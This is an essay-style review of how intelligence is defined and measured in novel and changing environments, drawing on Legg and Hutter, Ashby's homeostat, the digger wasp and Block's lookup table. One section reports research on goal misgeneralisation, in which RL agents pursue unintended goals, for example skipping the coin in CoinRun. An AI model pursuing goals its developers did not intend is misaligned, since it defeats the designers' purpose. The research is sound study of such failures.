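# Defining and Measuring Intelligence in Unforeseen and Variable Environments

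## Agents, environments and what makes conditions unforeseen

Intelligence has no agreed definition, but many definitions tie it to doing well in a wide range of circumstances, including ones that nobody prepared for. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, wrote of a faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances. The psychologist J. Drever wrote in 1952 of a capacity to meet novel situations. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, formalized the idea mathematically, starting from the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". Much of the appeal of such definitions is that they apply in principle to machines, animals and artificial creatures evolved in simulation. However, they use terms, such as "environment" and "novel", that are less clear than they seem.

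### The loop of observation, action and reward

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. The textbook chapter *Computational Intelligence and Knowledge* lists worms, dogs, thermostats, airplanes, humans and whole societies as examples. The environment is everything that the agent acts on and receives observations from. In formal work, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number representing how good the agent's situation is. The agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats, producing a history written o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂ and so on. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each possible action, for every possible history. The environment is a similar rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.

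Legg and Hutter illustrate how an agent interacts with its environment with a game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will show heads. A correct guess wins both coins and a wrong one wins nothing. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the settled coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess "one". If both coins are equally biased and land heads more than two-thirds of the time, "two" is the better guess. A player who keeps count of the results will find this out, unlike one who always guesses "one".

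Reward takes the place of a goal here. An agent with a built-in goal would be limited to that goal, and explaining a goal in words would work only for agents that understand language, which excludes dogs. A reward signal avoids both problems, much as treats do in animal training. The agent always pursues reward, and whoever sets up the environment decides what earns it.

Success is then the total reward over time, but the length of time still has to be chosen. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that soon earns 0.9 at every step with one that spends 80 steps exploring, at an average of 0.2, and earns 1.0 at every step afterwards. After 100 steps the totals are about 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at around step 640 and then stays ahead. A standard remedy is to discount later rewards, multiplying a reward *i* steps away by γ^*i*, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 0.7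 ten steps away counts for about 0.42. But which agent is better now depends on γ, so discounting restates the problem more than it solves it. The choice of γ matters a good deal when conditions change, because an agent that has to learn about the change usually earns less at first and more later.

### How simple an environment is

A range of environments has to be ordered in some way, and Legg and Hutter order them by simplicity. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest program that produces a thing.

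```
01010101010101010101010101010101
11010001100101110100011110100110
```

A program for the first string can just print "01" sixteen times. The second string has no evident pattern, and the obvious program for it contains the whole string. If both strings were a million digits long, the first program would hardly grow, since only the number of repetitions changes, while the second would have to contain all million digits. Most strings are patternless like the second. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length has a program ten or more digits shorter than itself.

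Program length depends on the programming language, so it is measured relative to a chosen language, or universal computer, called the reference machine. K(x) is the length l(p) of the shortest program p for which the reference machine U gives U(p) = x. Somebody could design a language in which a single instruction prints the second string above, and in that language it would be the simpler of the two. The usual reply is that any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so changing the machine adds at most the translator's length to K(x), whatever the string. That addition is negligible for a string of a trillion digits but not for one of 32, because the translator may well be longer than the string. No program can compute K for every string, so in practice one has to approximate it.

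An environment's complexity is likewise the length of the shortest program for its rule. The game with fair coins is simple, but a game whose bias followed a table of a million arbitrary entries would be complex.

### Variable, new and unforeseen

This formalism does not mark when an environment has changed. A coin game whose bias flips after the hundredth round is a single environment, with a slightly longer program than a game with a fixed bias. Whether conditions are unforeseen depends on how they relate to someone's plans or past experience.

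A thermostat works in a variable environment, where conditions change over time or from place to place within a range that may be known. In the gas-fired thermostat that the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described in *Design for a Brain* (1952), warmth expands a capsule, which moves a lever that turns down the gas and shrinks the flame. By choosing this chain of effects, the designer provided for all the variation between winter nights, but not for a lever fitted backwards. With the lever reversed, warmth turns the gas up, and the temperature moves further and further from the intended level.

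The case is different when a rat has learned that the right fork of a maze leads to food and an experimenter moves it to a maze where only the left fork does. The second maze is new to the rat but not to the experimenter. It is probably not new in kind to rats in general, since their ancestors must often have found that food had moved. Ashby notes that rats usually reverse their choice.

Conditions that are new to a household robot may also be new to its designer. The engineer Steve Wozniak proposed a well-known test in which a robot must enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, distinguishes the ability to handle situations new to the system from the ability to handle situations new to both the system and its developer. If the coffee is on a high shelf in a kitchen the robot has never entered, the situation is new to the robot,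 but the developer may have written a routine for searching shelves. A type of coffee machine that nobody on the development team had heard of is new to both. *Analogue-digital systems with modes of physical behaviour* (2014) similarly defines a known unknown as an event that the designers knew might happen and wrote software to handle, such as an extra car joining a robot race after the start, and an unknown unknown as one that they neither expected nor wrote software for.

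Calling conditions "unforeseen" requires saying who did not foresee them. Conditions are unforeseen for an agent if its designer did not plan for them or, in the case of an animal, if they did not shape its ancestors through natural selection.

Researchers who build tests of novelty have come to a similar view, at least about the agent's side. *NovelGym* (2024), which presents a test environment for agents in open-ended worlds, describes novelty as "intrinsically agent-relative". In *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) define a state of the world as new to an agent when its dissimilarity from every state the agent has experienced exceeds some threshold. The measure of dissimilarity depends on the task, and experience includes everything that has happened to the agent, whether or not the agent remembers it. This definition does not depend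 on what the designer had in mind. The designer's expectations have more bearing on the definition used by SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, which *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) quotes. Under that definition, novel situations violate the assumptions in an agent's model of the world, and those assumptions often come from the people who built the agent.

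Natural selection has no foresight, so whether a condition is unforeseen for an animal has to be judged by the animal's evolutionary history. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, counts a condition as evolutionarily novel when it prevents a trait from doing what selection favoured it for, or makes it do so less well. Nectar where no bee has fed before is not novel in this sense, because the bees' dance guides them there as it would anywhere. Trees darkened by factory smoke were novel for pale English moths, whose colouring had hidden them against lichen.

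Whether a condition counts as novel still depends partly on how it is described. Vegetarianism can seem novel because all human ancestors ate meat until recently, or familiar because every society has dietary taboos. Cofnas expects some conditions to be partly novel and partly familiar. Designers face the same ambiguity, since an engineer who gives a kitchen robot a learning algorithm has foreseen that kitchens will differ, but not how.

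### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby built a machine that could recover from disturbances he had not listed in advance. He started by defining behaviour as adaptive if it keeps an organism's essential variables, such as body temperature or blood sugar, within physiological limits. Success therefore means staying within those limits rather than maximising a reward. The idea is still in use, for instance in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026).

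The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and the variables to keep within bounds are the magnets' deviations from their central positions. Each unit puts out a current proportional to its magnet's deviation. That current passes through components that set its direction and strength, then helps to turn the magnets of the other three units. Depending on the components' settings, the magnets either return to the centre whenever someone pushes them aside or swing away faster and faster after any small movement.

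The feedback described so far works like a thermostat's. Ashby's innovation was a second feedback loop that changes the settings. When a magnet swings out to about 45 degrees, a relay closes and a stepping switch moves to its next position, which gives that unit new settings. Ashby took the values for these positions from a published table of random numbers, so the next settings are no more likely to work than the last. The switch moves again every two or three seconds until the magnet is back within bounds, and the settings then stay as they are. Four switches with 25 positions each give 390,625 combinations. Ashby called systems of this kind ultrastable.

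In a run with a single unit of the homeostat, Ashby reversed a connection so that the machine's correction pushed the wrong way. The magnet moved further and further out of position until the switch changed to a new setting, which happened to work. He reversed the connection again, and this time three settings failed before the fourth held. A more telling test used a complication he thought of only after the machine was complete. He joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they had to move together. The machine became unstable, changed its settings and settled down. When he removed the fibre it became unstable again, so the settings it had reached depended on the fibre. Ashby compared the homeostat with an ordinary automatic pilot. If its connections to the ailerons were reversed, the automatic pilot would keep steepening every roll, whereas a homeostat in its place would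 do so only until the roll grew large enough to trigger new settings.

The fibre was unforeseen, but Ashby had chosen the variables, their limits and the stock of settings, and the machine could not have adapted to a disturbance that none of those settings could correct. Ashby acknowledged other failings. The homeostat reacts only once a variable is already near its limit, so it cannot avoid a state that does fatal damage at the first encounter. After adapting to a second environment, it must adapt to the first all over again. Random search also becomes impractically slow as the number of environments a setting must suit grows. If each setting has a one-in-ten chance of being stable in any given environment, and finding a stable one for a single environment takes a second on average, then finding one that suits three environments at once takes about a minute and a half, and finding one that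 suits twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries.

### Three ways of coping with change

An agent can perform as well as before in a changed environment without adapting to the change. Boult and colleagues show this in CartPole, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Their agent predicts the result of each push using the physics of the original world, and it never revises that physics. When they changed gravity or the length of the pole within reasonable limits, the agent did just as well as before, although its predictions were now wrong. When they added a sideways force on the cart, its performance fell, and a stronger force made it fall further. The sideways force changes which push is correct, while moderate changes in gravity apparently do so too rarely to matter, if at all.

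Another way is to respond to conditions by rules fixed in advance. A thermostat works like this, and so does much of the body. When blood sugar falls too low, adrenaline makes the liver release more, and when it rises too high, insulin makes the liver take it up. Outside the conditions that shaped it, such a response may still work, or it may do harm. *Rapid environmental change in games*, a study of how animals react to human disturbance, presents the hypothesis that their reactions depend on links between cues and responses that evolved in ancestral settings. Some of these reactions help, and others lead the animals into traps. A designer cannot cover every case by writing more rules. Dusparic (2021), in *Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems*, says that capturing all possible changes in advance is unfeasible, and impossible where the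 changes are unknown. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, gives the example of an hour's walk through a city, which involves far too many interacting variables for anyone to work out every response and store it in a table.

An agent can also work out a response after the change has come. The homeostat does this by blind trial, as did a rat, at first, when the psychologist Mowrer put it in a box with an electrified floor, where pressing a pedal stopped the shocks. The rat jumped, squealed and bit at the grill until it happened to press the pedal, and after the tenth trial it usually went straight there. Thórisson describes a less blind method, in which an agent reasons from models built from experience and can dismiss a bad idea without trying it.

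The last two ways are not sharply distinct. A policy gives an action for every possible history, so even the coin player's habit of counting heads is a rule fixed in advance. They differ in where the information about the new condition comes from. A thermostat's designer supplied the correct response to cold, while the coin player has to estimate the coins' bias by counting heads.

Definitions of intelligence vary on whether this difference matters. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of an agent's capacities and place no limits on its inner workings. A fixed response gets credit wherever it succeeds, and it scores poorly overall only because it fails in so many other environments. But they do not take a single success as evidence of intelligence. In one of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and hands one over for each "yes", but will shoot the player for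 a "yes" in the thirteenth round. A dim player who has missed the pattern and says "no" in that round survives by what they call "dumb luck", even though "yes" was the intelligent choice.

Others judge an agent's intelligence by how it came to succeed. Chollet regards a hard-coded chess program as a product of its programmers' intelligence, not a sign of its own. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang calls a system instinctive if experience cannot change what it does, however capable it may be, and identifies intelligence with how fast capability rises rather than how high it is. Wang holds that the instinctive system is more stable and efficient in an environment that stays the same or changes predictably, and that the adaptive system has the advantage only when change is unpredictable.

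Part of the disagreement is about time. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child, who learns faster, is as intelligent as an adult, who currently makes fewer mistakes. An agent that can handle a problem immediately may be relying on experience, and one that handles it eventually may just have tried everything. They therefore settle on describing intelligence as the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows.

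Definitions also depend on where the agent's boundary is drawn. Chollet observes that his two kinds of generalisation coincide if the developer counts as part of the system, in which case even a thermostat would be credited with its designer's foresight. Wang draws the boundary around the individual. Roughly, he treats intelligence as change within an individual that is driven by experience, and evolution as change within a species that is not. The homeostat fits neither description well, because experience triggers changes within a single machine, but chance alone determines what it tries next.

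## Success without intelligence, and intelligence without success

If intelligence is doing well in a wide range of environments, then whatever does well in many of them is intelligent, and whatever does badly is not. Both conclusions seem to have exceptions, since bacteria live almost everywhere without seeming intelligent, and clever people sometimes fail because they think for too long. How much these cases count against a definition depends on what the definition is for.

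### How to judge a definition

Around 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same kind of disagreement over probability, which scholars defined in many incompatible ways. His method, which he called explication, was to replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one. He held that we can judge whether such a replacement is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than another, but not whether it is correct. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, uses Carnap's four criteria to compare definitions of intelligence.

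One criterion is similarity, which requires the new concept to fit most of the cases in which people used the old one. This rules out defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres. The match can be loose. Ordinary speech once counted whales as fish, but zoologists adopted a concept of fish that excludes whales because it was more useful for their work. Exactness requires the rules for applying the concept to be definite enough to connect it to the rest of science, as molecular motion connects temperature. Chen adds that the wording should mean the same for people and machines. "Memory" does not, since an engineer can fill a computer's memory or add more to it. A concept is fruitful if it helps scientists state general laws. The last criterion is simplicity, which Carnap wanted only as far as the other three allow.

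On this view, a definition can survive some counterexamples. If it classes a few odd things as intelligent, it loses some similarity but may gain more in exactness or fruitfulness. But "intelligence" may cover two concepts, how well an agent does and how it manages to do so. Carnap concluded that people had been using "probability" in this way, for both the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no single definition could serve for both. Chen hopes for a single meaning of "intelligence" and settles on the ability to predict and to benefit from the predictions.

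Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, has a related aim, a notion of intelligence that psychologists, biologists and AI researchers could share. He sets five desiderata for it:

- **Species-neutrality:** it should not favour one species, for instance by making language the test.
- **Origin-neutrality:** it should not favour evolved systems over built ones, or the reverse.
- **Multiple realisability:** it should leave open what kind of mechanism produces intelligence.
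- **Epistemic distinctiveness:** it should do explanatory work that "cognition" and "rationality" do not already do.
- **Responsiveness to scientific practice:** it should start from the way scientists use the word, though it may refine that use.

Epistemic distinctiveness is close to Carnap's fruitfulness, and responsiveness is close to his similarity. Coelho Mollo doubts that most interesting concepts outside the basic sciences have strict definitions, so nothing on the list corresponds to exactness.

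### General, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive

Coelho Mollo looks only at behaviour because of the first three desiderata. On his account, a system is intelligent if its behaviour is often enough general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive. General behaviour is appropriate in many different circumstances, and goal-directed behaviour suits goals that the system plausibly has. Flexible behaviour changes appropriately when circumstances are new, changing or uncertain, while adaptive behaviour changes appropriately because of what has happened to the system before. A rat behaves flexibly if it finds a way round a fallen branch, and adaptively if it takes the new route straight away the next day.

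Coelho Mollo offers these features as symptoms of intelligence, not its essence. The words "often enough" exclude one or two successes that are better explained by luck. The demand for generality excludes systems that do only one kind of task, such as recognising objects in pictures. He suggests that the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo chose their moves rationally without being intelligent.

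Since behaviour can be more or less general and flexible, a definition of intelligence may or may not set a minimum. A liberal view sets none, so it counts most or all living things and machines as intelligent to some degree, including bacteria, fungi and plants. Coelho Mollo prefers a threshold, though a vague one. He reasons that scientists already have a broad notion of cognition, which may well apply to bacteria and plants, so calling them slightly intelligent adds almost nothing to calling them cognitive. He argues that a liberal who then drew further distinctions between bacteria and crows would be bringing back the threshold under another name. Bacteria could still meet the threshold if they showed the four features often enough, and whether they do is a matter for experiment.

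This argument is persuasive about what the word "intelligence" should mean, but less persuasive about how to measure it. A scale that includes the lowest levels can be useful even if nobody cares much about them, just as a thermometer can be useful at temperatures nobody calls warm. Coelho Mollo's account also gives no way to rank two agents when one is more general and the other is more flexible.

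### Organisms that thrive almost anywhere

A common objection to defining intelligence by success is that cockroaches and bacteria would outrank humans. They feed and multiply in a far wider range of places than people do, except perhaps in space.

A simple fix is to require success at a wide range of goals as well as in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter's formal version already does this, because the environment determines what earns reward. A cockroach would have to do well at guessing coins and following road signs as well as at finding crumbs. The formal version also treats the body as part of the environment, since the agent is only whatever chooses the actions, so a hard shell or a high rate of reproduction does not in itself count towards the agent's intelligence. The requirement can still apply to a real animal, even if it lives in one world and ultimately has one goal.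 The animal meets many smaller goals on the way, and an experimenter can give it new ones by putting food behind a lever.

The bacterial case also mixes up individuals and lineages. Some bacteria live in hot springs and others in the human gut, but a bacterium from one would usually die in the other. Much of the group's success comes from selection among vast numbers of descendants, and no individual bacterium had to work out how to live in both.

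Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, holds that intelligence in biology is the ability to survive, so every living thing is intelligent, and a reflex that serves an organism is no less intelligent for being inflexible. This definition is nearly useless for comparing a cockroach with a crow, because both are alive. Bruiger himself needs a second concept when he asks why general intelligence evolves in some lineages and not in others, since that question makes sense only if general intelligence is something other than the ability to survive. He suggests that stable conditions favour automatic behaviour, while unstable ones favour a general ability that needs brain tissue that takes a lot of energy to maintain.

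### The digger wasp's routine

Behaviour that looks intelligent can turn out to be a fixed routine when something interrupts it. The usual example is *Sphex*, a digger wasp that stocks its burrow with paralysed crickets for its young to eat. The wasp leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes inside, apparently to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. The engineer Dean Wooldridge wrote in a popular 1963 book that if someone moves the cricket a few inches while the wasp is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and repeats the inspection, and that on one occasion this happened forty times. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent.

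Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre also reported that in another colony of the same species, the first wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three trials, and its neighbours soon did the same. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test with a related wasp, which gave up the inspection after four removals on two days and after seven on another. Wooldridge's source described the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left it out.

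Later experiments gave mixed results too. In one species of *Ammophila*, another kind of digger wasp, the loop lasted up to twenty rounds, and in a second species at most three or four. In the most thorough test, reported in 1985, Jane Brockmann studied 31 wasps and moved each one's prey to fifteen different positions in turn. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the loop by dragging the prey in, five stopped looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons.

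The repetition may not be foolish. Wasps of some species use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so a wasp that skipped it would have to learn a new way of getting the prey in. Brockmann thought going in again was almost certainly an adaptive response to prey that can easily get stuck. The same insects also do much more impressive things. The Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends and his wife altered the number of caterpillars in artificial nests and found that a wasp adjusts how much food she brings according to what she found on a single inspection. She can keep track of several nests this way, and the effects of an inspection last into the next day.

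Moving the cricket is still a sensible kind of test, because it changes the circumstances and shows whether the behaviour changes appropriately, without the need to look inside the wasp. The mistake was to generalise from one small part of the routine, in some of the wasps, to insects in general. By Coelho Mollo's criteria, digger wasps are somewhat flexible and adaptive, but their generality is unclear because most of the evidence concerns nests and prey.

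### Luck and resources

Luck is easier to deal with than routine. Legg and Hutter's measure uses expected reward, which averages over chance, and a tester can approximate it by repeating the trial. Repetition does not correct for unequal resources, because a rich bidder keeps winning auctions and a strong animal keeps winning fights whether or not they are clever. The natural remedy is to compare agents with the same body and resources.

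Memory and computing power are harder to equalise because they are part of the agent. With enough of both, an agent could try every possibility or store the right response to each one. The philosopher Ned Block considered the extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

### Block's look-up table

Block's target was a definition descended from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. To avoid relying on judges, who are easily fooled, Block stated the definition as a capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks whatever. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not having more of it than someone else. His argument runs as follows:

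1. In one hour, people can type only a finite number of different conversations.
2. A very large and clever team could in principle record every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible.
3. A machine that looks up its replies in this record would have the capacity to reply sensibly, for an hour, to anything anyone typed.
4. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
5. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

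The machine is simple. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. The judge's next remark narrows the choice to conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write down what one particular person would say, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha.

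The argument also applies to agents that do more than type. An agent could have senses of limited precision, like a camera that takes pictures of black and white dots, and still be intelligent. Over a limited time, it could receive only a finite number of different series of observations, and programmers could in principle list a response to each. That list would be a complete policy. A thinking agent and a table of its responses must therefore get the same score on any measure that depends only on an agent's policy.

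Block's argument depends almost entirely on the claim that the machine would not be intelligent. He says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun. He compares it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, so that his brilliant games are no evidence of his own brilliance.

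Block rejects the view that every machine owes its abilities to its designers, because designers can give a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, and what it then works out is its own. Bruiger attributes a machine's intelligence to its creators unless the machine is an artificial organism that maintains itself. This seems too strong, because a program that learns a game its programmers cannot play has done something they did not do, whether or not it maintains itself.

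In a footnote, Block imagines the same machine coming into existence by cosmic accident, with no programmers, and considers it just as unintelligent because its processing is just as elementary. On his view, then, the table's lack of intelligence doesn't depend on somebody having foreseen every question. This is awkward for any definition based on unforeseen conditions, because the accidental table answers every question even though nobody planned for any of them. Its success could be called luck, but all the luck occurred before the test began, so no amount of repeated testing would expose it.

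The best-known objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block starts from an estimate that English has 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the definition was a claim about the concept of intelligence, so a counterexample only has to be logically possible. He adds that a smaller vocabulary, a more compact way of storing the conversations and a few conversational tricks might make it physically possible to imitate an ordinary, easily distracted person.

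Dennett suggested amending the definition so that intelligence would be the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block regards this as a concession, since it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also argues that if an agent need only postpone the exponential growth, some version of the table may qualify as intelligent, and if it must avoid that growth altogether, humans may not.

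*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, reveals this. Block had considered one possible sign, ignorance of recent events, and answered that a castaway who has missed twenty-five years of news can still be intelligent.

Coelho Mollo sets this case aside because his account is a working tool for real systems and realistic future ones, and he expects such tools to fail in contrived cases. This is reasonable by Carnap's standards, because misclassifying an object that nobody can build makes a definition only slightly less similar to the concept it is meant to replace. Block's argument succeeds against the claim that intelligence is simply a capacity to behave in certain ways, but it weakens the claim that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence much less.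 The table's physical impossibility even strengthens that second claim, because if no table can cover an hour of unrestricted conversation, an agent that gets through many such hours must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

Small lookup tables are possible, however. A pupil who has memorised the answers to last year's exam is using one, and will do well as long as the questions stay the same.

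### When being clever does not pay

In some environments the more intelligent agent does worse. The simplest examples are artificial, such as a powerful being that examines every agent and fines the clever ones. More realistically, someone looking for a business partner may find it easier to trust a person who obviously could not devise a fraud, so a cleverer candidate loses the contract without having made a mistake.

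Success can also fall and then rise again as understanding improves. Suppose there is a traffic jam on the motorway. A driver who has not heard about it stays on the motorway. A better-informed driver turns off onto a side road, along with thousands of others, and gets stuck there. A third driver expects this and stays on the motorway, which has now cleared, and arrives no earlier than the first.

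A definition based on many environments can accommodate these cases, since an agent can lose in one environment and still do better overall. But if more intelligence means more success overall, nobody can discover that intelligence fails to improve overall success. People who ask whether a larger brain was worth having, or whether a more sophisticated program does better in practice, usually think the answer could be yes or no. They need some way to identify intelligence apart from the results. The definition is therefore less fruitful in Carnap's sense, because it makes a statement that could have been an empirical law true by definition.

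Thinking takes time and energy, and a wasp that reconsidered each step of her routine might lose her prey to a rival. The formal loop of observation and action doesn't fully account for this, because the environment waits for the agent to act. In a real environment, a quick reflex may work better than a correct answer that arrives too late. Calling the slow thinker unintelligent for misjudging how long to think is fair if it could have known that time was short, but less fair if its careful method would have succeeded almost anywhere else.

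### Competent agents with the wrong goal

An agent can also keep its skills in a new environment but use them for something that earns no reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this, which they call goal misgeneralisation, a term from a 2022 paper by Shah and colleagues. Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put it in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, apparently because it had learned to go right.

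Deciding that an agent has the wrong goal, as opposed to none, takes some care. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its path through the environment, τ:

```
p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)
p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)
```

The first line gives the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing a goal, averaged over possible goals R. The second averages instead over "devices" d, which are policies that pursue no particular goal. The weights η represent how plausible each goal or device was beforehand. An agent misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average, the first probability is higher than the second. An agent that falls into the nearest pit also gets a low reward, but a device explains its behaviour better than a goal does.

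The researchers found the same pattern in other games. A simulated mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In a game where keys open chests and only chests earn reward, an agent trained with few keys kept collecting keys when it had more than it could use. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved behaviour on the new levels.

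Such a small amount is not always enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from its substitute. In two of their three games, agents trained in the standard way kept pursuing the substitute until the share reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough. The substitute can persist because, if reward runs from 0 to 1 and only a share α of levels distinguishes the goals, an agent that perfectly pursues the substitute loses at most α on average. Training that stops within a margin ε of the best possible score may therefore leave the agent pursuing the substitute whenever α is no larger than ε.

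Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. For a mouse that always goes to the corner, those are the mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so it meets more and more of them. In theory, ideal training of this kind rules out goal misgeneralisation across all the levels the designer's generator can produce. Existing methods usually beat standard training but sometimes failed, and in the game with keys and chests one of them did worse because it estimated the shortfall badly. The guarantee also does not extend to levels outside the designer's range, which limits its use for unforeseen conditions.

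These mistaken goals seem to be fairly predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour in small mazes, most of them on one object and then another. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had shapes or colours it had never seen. They used each agent's choices to give every object a score, and these scores correctly predicted about 90% of its choices on pairs not used to calculate them. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had favoured colour, preferring the yellow gem to the line. Which feature matters more therefore probably depends on the details of the objects and the network.

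The coin experiment is still a standard illustration, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain how AI models can acquire goals that their developers did not intend. Its implications for intelligence are less clear. Judged by reward alone, the coin-skipping agent does about as badly as one that cannot jump. By Coelho Mollo's account, it may do rather well, because its behaviour suits a goal that it plausibly has. The agent also could not tell from the training levels which goal the designers meant, so they are partly responsible for the failure. However, the agent did not keep learning during the test. This is a real shortcoming, because an agent that kept learning could have noticed that reaching the end of the level no longer earned a reward and adjusted its behaviour.

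A goal attributed to an agent has to predict what the agent does in further tests. If it only had to fit the behaviour already seen, one could say that an agent in a pit had wanted to be there. In CoinRun, the agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, but further tests by Langosco and colleagues favoured the simpler explanation that it was moving right.

### What to add to success

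Success is evidence of intelligence when other explanations are weak. The agent has to succeed often enough to make luck unlikely, and across a range of goals it did not choose. Agents being compared need similar bodies and resources. The tester also has to know enough about the agent's past to rule out that its designer, its training or selection among its ancestors had already supplied the response. Otherwise the agent may only be repeating a solution it did not work out itself.

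That history is often unknown. A limit on memory and computation can then help, because an agent without room to store every answer has to derive some of them. Changing the conditions in several ways also helps, if the changes affect more than one small part of what the agent does. Low reward in a new environment counts against an agent's competence only if the agent also does badly at the goal that best predicts its behaviour, and had the time and information to do better.

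## Legg and Hutter's definition and what it assumes

Legg and Hutter developed the one-sentence definition behind universal intelligence from a collection of definitions. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71, of which 18 come from dictionaries, encyclopaedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter themselves. The psychologist E. Boring held that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure, H. Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity", and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky called it the ability to solve hard problems.

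Legg and Hutter identified three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Together, these define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The first published version, in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005), had "general ability" where later versions have "ability".

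Legg and Hutter's definition does not mention reasoning, planning or learning, although 52 experts had named all three in a joint statement. Legg and Hutter reply that the definition covers these capacities indirectly, because an agent without them would fail in many environments. They reject L. M. Terman's definition, "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", because it would require a definition of abstract thinking. Another psychologist had defined intelligence partly as knowledge possessed, and they ask whether that would make a library intelligent.

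Legg and Hutter used judgment in choosing which common features to include. At least four of the AI researchers' definitions mention limits on time, speed or computation, but Legg and Hutter deliberately left these out of their own definition.

### The formula

The formal version turns each part of the sentence into a term:

```
Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)      summed over all environments μ in E
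```

Here π is the agent's policy, V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for that environment, and E is the set of environments considered. The result, Υ (capital upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

Over an unlimited future, an agent that earns 0.5 at every step and one that earns 0.9 both accumulate infinite reward, so their totals do not distinguish them. Discounting later rewards by a factor γ keeps the totals finite, but it also limits how far ahead the agent has reason to look to roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 20 steps when γ is 0.95. For any such horizon, some task needs a longer one. Looking five steps ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter considered weighting a reward *i* steps away by 1/*i*², which makes an agent look further ahead as it gets older. They preferred the simpler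 approach of admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.

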